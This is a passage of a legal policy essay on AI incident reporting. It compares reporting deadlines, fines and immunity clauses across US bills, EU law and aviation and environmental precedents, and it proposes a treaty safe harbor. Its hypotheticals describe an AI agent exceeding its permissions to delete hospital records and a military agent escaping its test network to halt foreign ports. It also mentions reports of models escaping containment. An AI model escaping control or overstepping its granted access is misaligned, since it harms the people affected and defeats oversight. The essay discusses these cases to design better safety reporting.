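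The narrower wording lets prosecutors use a report against outsiders, such as thieves who stole a model. But it also gives engineers a motive to keep bad news from the company's lawyers, and the company can report only what its engineers tell it. Extending the protection to the developer's employees would remove much of that motive and still let prosecutors use reports against outsiders.

The bill also lacks the spill clause's exception for perjury and false statements. The Commerce Department could fine a developer for filing a misleading report, since it may use the report to enforce the bill's requirements. But prosecutors probably could not charge the developer with making a false statement, because they would have to use the report as evidence against it. The engineer's employer might therefore do better to report that the break-in lasted ten minutes than to admit that it lasted all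 weekend.

The drafters were more careful about companies that avoid looking for problems. Behavior that a test was designed to provoke is exempt from reporting if the model is not in use and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in use. Developers can therefore run harsh tests without having to report every failure. The weakness is that the developer decides whether a failure indicates anything about real use.

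### Fines that grow by the day

The same bill would allow a fine of up to $2 million for a violation and count each day as a separate offense, so fines could far exceed the caps in state laws, which IAPP puts at between $1 million and $3 million. If a developer hid an incident for 90 days and the report was due after seven, the fine under the federal bill could reach $166 million, while California's limit is $1 million for a violation.

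In the earlier example of a company facing $100 million in damages and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty for silence had to be at least $350 million. The fine of $2 million a day would reach that amount after 175 days, but California's fine would always remain far below that amount.

The EU has potentially the largest fines for failing to report, but it gives those who do report almost no protection. A general-purpose model provider that breaks the AI Act can owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

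A daily fine also discourages companies that are already late from reporting. A developer that comes forward on day 90 gives the government evidence that it missed the seven-day deadline, and the bill allows the government to use the report to prove the violation. The developer could owe $166 million, on top of the other consequences it had hoped to avoid by keeping quiet. The bill tells the Secretary to consider good faith when setting a fine, but a company can't predict how much that would reduce the amount. A fixed discount for companies that report late but voluntarily, modeled on EPA's Audit Policy, would work better.

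| Rule | Deadline | Maximum fine for a company's silence | Where the report may not be used as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Immediately | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss | Criminal cases against individuals in charge |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of sales | No limit |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | $1 million per violation | No limit |
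| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No limit |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | No set fine | Any court or regulatory proceeding |
| GDPR with Germany's act | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% of sales | Criminal and fine proceedings against the notifier |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | $2 million a day | Any case against the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | 72 hours | $1 million a day | No limit |

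### The three larger bills

The bills getting the most attention in December 2026 are broader but, judging by their published terms, offer less protection to those who report incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. It covers licensing, testing and liability but mentions no protection for a company that reports an incident.

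The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, has the most detailed reporting section. It gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they learn facts that would support a reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred. Under the Moran bill, the period starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The FRONTIER wording is stricter with companies that ignore signs of an incident. When Summit Midstream heard about the barrels missing from its pipeline, it could have argued that it hadn't yet formed a belief, but it could hardly have denied knowing the facts.

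The July text protects developers who report no more than the state laws do. The Commerce Department must limit access to reports to staff with a specific need to know, and must anonymize its yearly report to Congress. But any state attorney general may choose to receive the reports and then sue the developer for breaking the reporting rules. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The section does not limit how the agency may use the information, so the most urgent reports would carry the greatest legal risk.

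Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. That would give developers another reason to worry about what they report, since the regulator reading about one model's failure may also be deciding whether to approve the next.

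The third, the SAFE AI Act, would mandate incident reporting and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promises due process but mentions no limit on the use of reports. Hashim and colleagues explain that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and place government evaluators inside AI companies.

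Those last two measures have opposite effects on the incentive to report. Wider liability makes reporting more expensive. If the damages in the earlier example doubled to $200 million, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would rise from $350 million to $750 million. But having an evaluator inside the company makes silence much riskier. If that raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, the necessary penalty would fall to about $83 million, even with the doubled damages. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that resident evaluators could do more to encourage reporting than an immunity clause, at least for incidents inside the largest companies. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

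### Sharing without a safe harbor

Some in the industry would rather start sharing incidents before Congress acts. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, published a draft scheme called SAFE for sharing AI incidents voluntarily. It is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act. Axios reported that the draft contains no formal safe harbor. Its backers replied that companies would share incidents without one.

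Some evidence suggests that developers will report incidents without incentives. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September, and developers clearly benefit from learning how a competitor's model escaped its controls before their own does the same. But companies that used EPA's Audit Policy mostly disclosed paperwork violations, even though EPA offered to waive most of the fine. A scheme that offers nothing in return will probably get many reports of failures that embarrass nobody. The developer with the missing network filter has little reason to report until the supplier has discovered the break-in.

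A private scheme can't keep its members' reports out of court, because only a legislature can do that. Members could promise not to sue one another over what they share, but that promise wouldn't bind prosecutors, regulators or the supplier. CIRCIA's protection for voluntary reports is a better model, although it applies only to reports made to CISA.

GovAI's recommendation to try out safe harbors before adopting them widely is sensible, given how little anyone knows about their effect. Too few companies build the most advanced models for a regulator to divide them into a group with protection and a group without. Instead, the regulator could offer protection for a fixed period and see whether companies report incidents sooner. The delay before a report is much easier to measure than it is for an oil spill, because computer logs usually record when a model did something it shouldn't have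 and when an employee first opened the alert.

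## A treaty safe harbor for companies and their staff

A regulator that tries out a safe harbor can make promises only for its own government. AI incidents cross borders easily, and a developer that reports one at home may still face prosecutors, regulators and victims abroad. A treaty could require every member to limit by law how officials may use a report and to penalize failure to report.

The treaty would have to work through national law because judges in most countries exclude evidence only when their own law requires it. A defendant would rely on the statute of whichever country was prosecuting. In a federation, that statute would also have to bind the states or provinces. Alaska prosecuted Hazelwood, and he could invoke a federal immunity clause only because Congress had written it to cover "any criminal case".

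### Why one country's promise is not enough

Suppose a developer is based in country A, its model does damage in country B, and the developer sells the model in country C. A can promise that its prosecutors won't use the developer's report, but that promise doesn't bind B or C. B can usually prosecute people who cause harm on its territory, wherever they were at the time, and C can fine a company that does business there. The engineer who wrote the report might be safe at home but risk arrest on a trip to B.

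A treaty that only required reporting would make this worse. Its main purpose would be to get A's warning to B in time to limit the damage, but the warning would also give B's government an account of what went wrong, written by the people responsible, that its prosecutors might otherwise never have obtained.

### Immunity within the United States and beyond it

American courts faced a similar problem because state and federal prosecutors can charge the same person. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), witnesses refused to answer questions about a work stoppage at the piers in Hoboken, New Jersey, even though they had immunity from New Jersey and New York, which had set up the commission by a compact. They still feared federal prosecution, and New Jersey's courts held them in contempt.

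The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may compel such testimony only if federal prosecutors cannot use it or "its fruits", meaning the evidence it leads to. The Court then barred federal prosecutors from using either, so the witnesses could be made to answer. An agreement had already protected them against two governments, and the Court's order added protection against the third. The Court could issue that order because one constitution bound all three governments and the Court could enforce it against all of them.

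No court has that power over foreign prosecutors. *United States v. Balsys* (1998) concerned a New York resident, Aloyzas Balsys, whom the Justice Department suspected of taking part in Nazi persecution in Lithuania. He refused to answer questions about the war, and a trial court found that he faced a real danger of prosecution in Lithuania and Israel. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Fifth Amendment does not cover fear of a foreign prosecution. One reason was that in *Murphy* the government could still get the testimony by granting immunity, but American judges cannot enforce immunity abroad, so if the privilege applied, the testimony of a witness like Balsys could be lost. Justices Breyer and Ginsburg dissented, reading *Murphy* as protecting anyone who reasonably fears prosecution by any government.

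The majority said the evidence would be lost "absent some sort of cooperative international arrangement", and a treaty could be that arrangement. The Court also left open whether a witness could claim the privilege if the United States and its allies had "substantially similar criminal codes" for international offenses and the United States gave immunity at home to collect evidence for its allies' prosecutions.

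An AI treaty that made members criminalize the same conduct and share reports could come close to that. American engineers might then argue that they need not report unless the other members also promised immunity. The argument is untested for incident reports, but Tuttle (2010), in *"Cooperative Prosecution" and the Fifth Amendment Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, noted that witnesses who had tried to use this exception in other settings had failed.

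US courts do give some protection to people whom a foreign government has forced to testify. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Allen* (2017) concerned two London bankers accused of manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Britain's financial regulator had made them testify under threat of prison. It promised not to use the testimony directly against them, but it could still use it to find other evidence. It then showed the testimony to a former colleague, Paul Robson, who took pages of notes and later became an important witness for American prosecutors. The appeals court threw out both convictions because the prosecutors could not show that the testimony had not affected Robson's evidence. The full court later declined to revisit the ruling, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Will Not Revisit Opinion Barring Testimony Compelled by Foreign Sovereigns*.

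*Allen* could therefore help a foreign engineer on trial in New York, if the judge treats a compulsory incident report like compelled testimony rather than like the name a driver must give after a crash. It would not help the company, which has no privilege against self-incrimination, or anyone on trial outside the United States. One person reading the compelled testimony was enough to spoil the prosecution in *Allen*, so an incident report that circulates can easily do the same.

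### Ships must report, with no immunity in return

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, already requires cross-border reporting. Article 8 requires a report without delay, and Protocol I sets out who must make it and what it must contain. The ship's master, or whoever is in charge, reports a discharge or probable discharge to the nearest coastal state. If the crew has abandoned the ship, the duty passes to the owner or operator. The state that receives the report must relay it to the ship's home country and to any other state that may be affected.

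MARPOL also obliges its members to punish violations severely enough to discourage them, but doesn't require them to limit how they use the reports. The American law implementing it, in the U.S. Code's *Incidents involving ships* and the sections after it, makes a knowing violation a felony and also sets no such limit. A court may pay up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. This makes staying silent riskier for a captain, because any member of the crew could claim the money.

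Under one provision of the U.S. Code, when a foreign ship breaks the rules, the United States may refer the case to the ship's home country instead of acting itself. An AI treaty could use a similar rule as an alternative to immunity. If members had to refer cases to a developer's home country, the developer would face one prosecutor, whose terms it knew in advance. But other members are unlikely to agree, because they would have to trust the home country to punish what may be one of its most valuable companies.

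MARPOL shows that states will accept common duties to report and to punish, but it provides no evidence that they would accept a common immunity.

### Aviation's protections and their exceptions

Civil aviation comes closer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards in annexes to the main aviation treaty. Under Annex 13, states are not to release witness statements or cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Annex 19 also protects safety reports, except where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity under national law.

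That last exception can be very wide, because some countries treat ordinary carelessness as a crime. States may also notify ICAO that their rules differ from an annex, which makes the protection weaker than a firm treaty commitment.

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 is more binding. It applies directly in every member state and bars authorities from using information from aviation safety reports to attribute blame or liability. Authorities may not start proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, they may not use a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions, and employers may not penalize staff over what they report. As worded, the ban on proceedings covers reports made anywhere in the EU, so it already seems to work as mutual recognition.

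The regulation's protections against proceedings and employers don't apply to wilful misconduct. They also don't apply to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The larger gap is in criminal law. The ban on proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", and member states may extend the protection to criminal cases but don't have to. The American spill clause, by contrast, applies only in criminal cases.

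One case shows what can happen in that gap. In April 2013, a Ryanair pilot over Switzerland asked to climb without giving a call sign. The controller, at the air traffic service Skyguide, didn't ask who was speaking and cleared the wrong Ryanair aircraft. The pilot who had asked climbed anyway and came within 1.5 kilometers horizontally and 198 meters vertically of a Portuguese airliner. Both crews followed a warning system's instructions to take evasive action, and nobody was hurt.

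Prosecutors punished the pilot, and in June 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld the controller's conviction for negligently disrupting public transport, which carried a suspended penalty of 18,000 francs. VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's commentary, criticized the trial court for relying solely on the safety investigators' analysis to judge the risk of collision, because the investigators' job is to prevent accidents, not to assign guilt. The EU regulation did not yet apply when the incident happened, but its exception for criminal law would have allowed the same result.

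Skyguide's *Federal Court rejects appeal by air traffic controller* called this the first legally binding conviction of a controller in Switzerland. But a Zurich court acquitted another controller over a near miss in 2012, according to Skyguide.

After a conviction in Zurich, Skyguide warned in *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture* that Switzerland's high reporting rates "may well decline", but the total did not fall. Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland* describes a rise in reports since 2019, and its *Air traffic accidents increase by 20% in Switzerland* gives 14,972 as the number the aviation office handled in 2025. The office attributed the increase to a better reporting culture, more traffic and interference with GPS signals.

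These totals are weak evidence that prosecution does no harm, because they include reports that don't incriminate the person filing them, such as reports of bird strikes and drunken passengers. The total could rise even while controllers report fewer of their own mistakes. In one presentation, the aviation office BAZL linked weak protection to mistrust and to reports that are too few and have too little detail, though this is a regulator's judgment rather than a measurement.

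The Swiss government now plans to strengthen protection by banning the use of people's own statements against them in criminal and administrative-criminal proceedings, and by narrowing the offense used against the controller (BAZL, 2026). The lower house passed the bill by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026, according to AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026). BAZL expects the ban to take effect in the third quarter of 2027.

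Switzerland imposed a duty to speak before it had protection in place for those who do. Its safety investigators used to have to tell people that they could refuse to answer, but Switzerland has dropped that rule, so people must in principle testify. FFAC's *Gesetzesaenderungen 2024 betr. Revision VSZV* (2025) leaves open whether an ordinance alone can enforce such a duty. A treaty should avoid this sequence by making each member's reporting duty start only when its protection does.

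### A specimen clause

The following wording is an illustration of what members might agree to.

1. Each member shall require companies in charge of AI systems to report AI incidents to its contact office. The report is due at once, and within 24 hours at the latest, if serious harm is continuing or imminent, and within 72 hours otherwise. Time runs from when the company or a responsible employee has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. An employee's report counts as the company's.
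2. Each member shall punish a knowing failure to report, separately from any punishment for the incident. It shall also punish retaliation against employees who report.
3. No member may use a report against the company that made it, or against anyone who works for that company, in a criminal case or a proceeding for a fine.
4. In a criminal case against such a person, prosecutors also may not use evidence they found by following up the report, unless searches or routine checks already in place would have produced it.
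5. Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not protect anyone who caused the incident deliberately. Paragraph 4 does not protect anyone who seriously disregarded an obvious risk or knowingly delayed the report. Prosecutors must prove these facts without using the report, except that they may use it to prove that it was late or false.
6. Each member shall apply paragraphs 3 to 5 to reports made in any other member. No member may pass a report to a government that has not accepted these terms.
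7. Victims keep their right to compensation and may use any evidence except the report itself. The contact office shall tell them which company's system was involved.

Unlike the Clean Water Act and the Moran bill, paragraph 3 protects both the company and its staff, which gives them less reason to hide information from each other. It also protects colleagues named in a report, as the EU's aviation rule does, so an engineer can warn a hospital without incriminating a friend.

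**The deadline.** A delay of a few hours matters when a system is still doing damage, but a company can rarely explain the cause that soon. The first report should therefore be short, with details to follow. Someone who reports late loses protection for evidence derived from the report but keeps it for the report itself, so they still have a reason to come forward.

**Fines as well as crimes.** The ban on using the report as evidence extends to fines, as Germany's rule on data breaches does. Regulators could still investigate after a report and fine the company using its logs. The company's protection would therefore be modest, and its main reason to report would be the penalty for not reporting. Barring evidence derived from the report from fine proceedings too would protect the company much more, but could make a company that reported first almost impossible to fine. Guerrero and Innes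 found that broad immunity laws were associated with more pollution, which is a reason not to go that far.

**Derived evidence.** Individuals get the wider protection because they risk prison and American law would probably require it wherever the privilege applies. The treaty would state in advance the exception for searches and routine checks that Alaska's courts reached in the Exxon Valdez case.

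**Exceptions.** Paragraph 5 is the hardest to get right. An engineer who has just caused a disaster can't know whether a court will later call the mistake serious disregard. If that finding removed all protection, people with the most to hide would have little reason to report. In such cases, the clause therefore lets prosecutors use evidence derived from the report, but not the report itself. The drawback is that a jury could not hear a reckless engineer's own confession.

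**Recognition by other members.** Treaties on legal assistance already let a state that sends evidence limit how the recipient uses it, and paragraph 6 applies the same idea to incident reports. Paragraph 6 would not bind countries outside the treaty, but A could still warn such a country by sending only what that country needs to stop the damage, such as the name of the system and how to shut it off. Even among themselves, members would be wise to keep the account of who did what in a separate document that prosecutors never see. The EU's aviation rule similarly keeps personal details out of national databases.

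The choice of contact office matters for the same reason. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina recalls clipping the corner of restricted airspace after misunderstanding a radio call, and reporting it to NASA. Accascina thinks the American aviation reporting system works because NASA cannot punish pilots and because those who report promptly get limited immunity for inadvertent violations.

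Victims seeking compensation can't use the report itself, but they learn whom to sue and can demand the logs. This removes the risk in the Moran bill that a developer could avoid paying for damage by reporting it first.

### A model that disrupts hospitals

Suppose a developer in A rents out an AI agent that maintains computer systems. On Monday one of its engineers widens the agent's permissions to finish a job faster and skips a required second check. At ten on Tuesday morning the engineer sees that the agent is deleting patient records at 40 hospitals in B. By noon the engineer has told A's contact office which agent is responsible, how to block it, and that nobody did the second check. A warns B half an hour later. The hospitals disconnect the agent and restore their records by evening. They have to postpone operations, but nobody dies.

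B has a law against negligently disrupting health care, much like the Swiss offense for transport. Without mutual recognition, B's prosecutors can read the engineer's admission to a jury. They can also use it to support a request to A for the permission logs and the engineer's messages. A's own prosecutors can't use the admission in either way, but the harm happened in B, where a prosecution is most likely.

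Under mutual recognition, B's prosecutors may use only evidence they would have found anyway. The hospitals' logs show which agent deleted the records, but not who widened its permissions. B probably can't convict the engineer unless it can show that a check already in place would have revealed who did. If the engineer had watched the deletions for a day before acting, that could count as serious disregard or knowing delay. The permission logs could then be used as evidence, but the admission still could not.

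| Risk after the report | Only A protects reporters | All members recognize the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on trial in A | No use of the report or derived evidence | The same |
| Engineer on trial in B | Full use of both, unless B's own law limits it | No use of the report or derived evidence |
| Company fined in A | No use of the report | The same |
| Company fined in B or C | Full use of the report | No use of the report, but other evidence allowed |
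| Hospitals suing in B | Full use of the report | No use of the report, but other evidence allowed |
| Customers leaving | No protection | No protection |

The result would be different if the United States were one of the countries. If it were B, *Allen* might protect the engineer even without a treaty, but not the company. If it were A, then under *Balsys* the engineer could not refuse to report for fear of prosecution in B, unless a court accepted the exception that case left open.

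Mutual recognition also affects how large the penalty for silence has to be. Suppose A could fine the company $10 million, and B and C together could fine it $40 million. The hospitals lose $20 million after a prompt warning, or $60 million without one. If the company says nothing, there is a 40% chance that someone traces the damage to it, and it would then owe $110 million. Silence therefore costs it $44 million on average.

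Assume that a regulator always wins if it can use the report and wins half the time if it can't. If only A protects reporters, reporting costs the company an average of $65 million: $5 million in A, $40 million in fines in B and C, and $20 million in compensation. Mutual recognition cuts the average foreign fines to $20 million and the total to $45 million. To make silence cost as much as reporting, A would need a penalty for silence of $52.5 million without mutual recognition, but only $2.5 million with it. These invented figures illustrate how a country has to threaten its own companies with larger penalties to get the same reports when its neighbors offer no protection.

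### Does it reward carelessness?

Critics can fairly object that the engineer who skipped the check will probably go free. The clause allows this so that the warning arrives by noon. The company still has to compensate the hospitals and may still be fined. Most of the financial pressure to prevent accidents therefore stays on the company, which is best able to prevent them because it can set and enforce the rules on permissions.

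Lawmakers may still refuse to grant immunity. In August 2026 a reader, Justin Flores, replied to CircleID that immunity for AI providers would be "a hard sell" after weeks of disclosures about models escaping containment. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI regulator that relies on volunteers has no such leverage. This is a good argument against relying on immunity alone, which is why the clause also includes a duty to report and a penalty. But reports are also more valuable when the regulator has fewer other ways to learn of an incident.

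The bargain is also uneven, which is a harder political problem. A country with many developers gets protection abroad for its own companies, while a country with none mostly gives up prosecutions of foreigners who have harmed its people. In return, the country without developers gets earlier warnings, which may be worth more than a few convictions but are easy to undervalue once patients have suffered. It might reasonably ask for more, such as compulsory insurance for developers, so that compensation doesn't depend on a lawsuit abroad.

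### Will companies report trivia to gain cover?

The record of EPA's Audit Policy suggests that companies will report some trivial incidents. Under the specimen clause, these reports would bring them little benefit, because a report protects whoever files it only for the incident it describes. A developer that reports a harmless glitch would gain no protection for a separate incident involving hospital records.

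A vague or very long report is more dangerous because an engineer's lawyer could later claim that prosecutors found all their evidence by following up something in it. The contact office can limit this risk by requiring a short standard form and recording exactly what each report contained and who read it. Prosecutors could then show that a piece of evidence came from another source.

Members could also set a threshold for compulsory reports. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated proposal for reporting by governments rather than companies, sets it at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The hospital incident would easily qualify. But a threshold based on harm leaves out near misses, such as a model that escapes its operator's control and does no damage.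 Those could go to a voluntary channel with the same protection. That channel would attract more trivial reports, but staff can sort reports by urgency, and the aviation office of a country as small as Switzerland already handles almost 15,000 a year.

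## Whether states could be offered the same bargain

A company that reports an AI incident fears prosecutors and regulators, whom a treaty can restrain through each member's courts. There is no such authority above a government that reports its own incident. Some of the same reasoning might still apply to governments. If they hold back warnings because other states would use the warnings as evidence, a treaty barring that use should lead them to warn sooner.

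Suppose country A's army is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. The agent escapes the test network and gets into the systems that run country B's ports, and the cranes stop. Within an hour, A's operators know what has happened and how to shut the agent down. B's military sees only an intrusion from addresses that belong to A's army. If A calls at once, B can stop the agent and has some reason to believe that A didn't mean to attack. But by calling, A also reveals that the agent was its own, which may be the hardest fact for B to prove.

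### What a state has to fear

Foreign prosecutors can charge a state's officials, though not the state itself. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. A's operators could face similar charges in B, and a warning that named them would make them easier to prosecute.

International law has almost no equivalent of a fine either. A state that breaks its obligations must end the breach and repair the harm, usually by paying compensation, but international courts don't add a sum as punishment. The European Union's top court is an exception, since it can fine member governments that ignore its rulings.

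Retaliation is a greater danger for a state than for a company. B could impose sanctions or take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations it owes to A until A puts things right. If B mistook the accident for an attack, it might strike back.

| What a company or its staff may face | Nearest equivalent for a state |
|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | None for the state, though its officials may face charges abroad |
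| A fine | Almost none |
| Clean-up costs and damages | Compensation, if the state broke an obligation or accepted liability in advance |
| Loss of customers or a licence | Embarrassment, lost trust and exposed military secrets |
| No close equivalent | Sanctions, countermeasures or armed retaliation |
| A penalty for silence | Rare in treaties, though a court may treat a failure to warn as a separate breach |

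Use immunity was designed for the first row, where a state has the least to fear.

### How a warning becomes evidence

An official statement can still seriously harm a government's case before the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel army, and for mines in Nicaraguan harbors. The United States withdrew after losing an early argument about jurisdiction, so the judges had to establish the facts without its help. In their judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), they treated press articles and books with caution. But they gave "particular probative value" to officials' statements that acknowledged facts unfavorable to their own state, on the reasoning that a government rarely volunteers something damaging unless it is true.

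The Court took the same approach in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), which concerned the Ugandan army's war in Congo. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid special attention to reliable evidence that went against the interest of the state supplying it. Some of the most damaging evidence came from Uganda itself, whose government had set up a commission under a judge, David Porter, to investigate claims that Ugandan soldiers were looting Congo's natural resources. The Court relied on the commission's findings when it held Uganda responsible. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for the war's damage, including $60 million for natural resources.

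A's call to B would have all the qualities the Court looks for. It would be official, made within hours by the people running the system, and plainly against A's interest. A lawyer in A's foreign ministry who knew these cases would want to review the wording first, and that review could delay the call by a whole morning.

A needs less protection if its call only passes on news about a private developer, because it then admits little. A state is responsible for what its army does, but it is generally responsible for harm caused by a company only if it directed the company's conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. In the Nicaragua case, the Court refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, even though the United States had paid and trained them, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred.

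The Court also can't hear a case unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for disputes under a particular treaty. In 1985, while the Nicaragua case was still pending, the United States gave notice that it would end its general acceptance. China's present government has never accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general. The two countries with the most advanced AI therefore have little reason to fear this use of a warning, unless they sign a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction.

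It is also unclear whether governments keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbors nothing for more than two days. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Many countries had to destroy food, yet none ever brought an international claim against the Soviet Union. Legal advisers may have expected claims at the time, but secrecy and embarrassment are the more natural explanation for the delay.

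### What a treaty could keep out

Three kinds of clause, of quite different strength, could limit the legal effect of a warning. A non-admission clause would still let B quote the warning to prove that the agent was A's and that it escaped at eight o'clock. A "without prejudice" clause preserves the rights both sides had before the warning, so A keeps its defenses and B keeps its claim, but it may not settle whether B can use the warning to prove that claim. To get something like use immunity, A would need the third kind, a promise that no member will submit the warning to any court or tribunal.

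International courts would probably respect such a promise. In 1927, in a dispute over a German-owned factory in Poland, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice said it could not take account of admissions governments had made in failed settlement talks. Courts want governments to be able to negotiate frankly, and the same reasoning applies to warnings. But a warning isn't an offer to settle, so a treaty would have to explicitly extend the rule to warnings.

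States have also long paid for damage without conceding fault. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada, which had received no warning from Moscow, claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. A non-admission clause would therefore follow a practice governments already accept, but for the same reason it would offer little benefit to a state that reports.

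Evidence that B finds by following up the warning is much harder to exclude. Once A has identified its agent, B's analysts will know where in their logs to look. B's intelligence service would never submit to a hearing about where its evidence came from, and the International Court has no detailed rules for excluding evidence. A promise of derivative-use immunity between states would therefore be almost impossible to enforce.

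A treaty has even less control over political reactions. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government reported it to the World Health Organization on November 24. Within two days, Britain, the United States and members of the European Union had announced restrictions on travelers from southern Africa. A global health treaty already required members not to restrict travel more than the science justified, but nobody could make them comply. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for detecting the variant quickly. A clause on evidence would not have prevented any of the harm to South Africa, because none of it came from a court.

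### A treaty under which states report themselves

The closest working precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It offers help instead of immunity. Under the procedure published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, a country that can't comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts" may report itself to the treaty's secretariat and explain why. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, a small group of member countries. Victor's *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* found that the committee played a central role in managing individual countries' cases in its first six years.

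The first countries to report themselves were Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland. In 1995 they announced together that they might miss the January 1996 deadline for ending their use of CFCs, then the most important of these chemicals. The committee examined their plans, and the treaty's members agreed on timetables. An international environmental fund helped pay to convert the factories. In return, the countries had to keep reporting their progress, and Russia also had to accept limits on its exports, which it resented. Russia missed the first dates in its timetable but stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

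Few countries have reported themselves since then. Most cases have begun when the secretariat compared a country's annual figures with its limits. Israel is a recent exception. According to UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations*, it reported in 2025 that its consumption of HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, had reached 4.33 tons in 2024, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Its limit was 1.6 tons. The committee noted Israel's explanation and that it was working on a plan to return to compliance but had not had time to finish it before the meeting.

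Such plans can last for years. The members approved Kazakhstan's in 2017, and the committee was still checking the country's figures in 2025. UNEP's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee* records "with appreciation" that Kazakhstan's data for 2024 showed it had kept its commitment.

The procedure gives no legal protection to a country that comes forward. It applies "without prejudice" to the ozone treaties' system for settling disputes (Sands and Galizzi 2012, *Non-Compliance Procedure*), so another member could in principle start a case over the same failure. The members also have a list of possible measures, ranging from assistance through formal cautions to suspending a country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and funding. Countries have come forward anyway, which suggests that practical help and tolerance from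 other members can matter more to a government than a rule about evidence.

### Why an accident is different

Ozone commitments limit annual totals, which countries must report whether or not they are within their limits. A government that admits it expects to miss a target is therefore disclosing what its own figures would soon reveal. It gains a hearing and perhaps some money, and loses little. By contrast, a government whose AI agent has just escaped may have a real chance of never being identified, so it may have more to lose by reporting itself.

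The process is also too slow for a case like the port example, where A's warning would be nearly worthless after three days. When the secretariat suspects a problem, it can ask the country for information, but it must normally allow three months for an answer before taking the matter further.

It also matters who gets hurt. Extra refrigerant from one country does slight damage to every country, so no single state has a claim worth bringing. If B's ports stopped, B would be an obvious victim, with a large bill and angry voters. Countries also usually miss ozone targets because they lack money or technology, which other members can supply, whereas A's army would probably not want foreign experts to help it with its agent.

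The ozone treaty also has a poor record with deliberately hidden violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government had not reported it, and may not have known how much illegal factories were making. Emissions fell after the discovery and the inspections that followed, so detection rather than self-reporting dealt with the problem.

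States also have a treaty for sudden accidents. Within five months of Chernobyl, they adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. It gives the reporting state very little protection, because governments that receive the information may use it without restriction unless the sender supplied it in confidence. The convention also makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would probably face the same demand for a military exception, which would cover A's agent.

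### Penalties for a state that stays silent

International law already has something like a penalty for failing to warn others of a known danger. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It later ordered Albania to pay nearly £844,000. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the United States broke the law by mining Nicaragua's harbors, and separately by not telling ships where the mines were.

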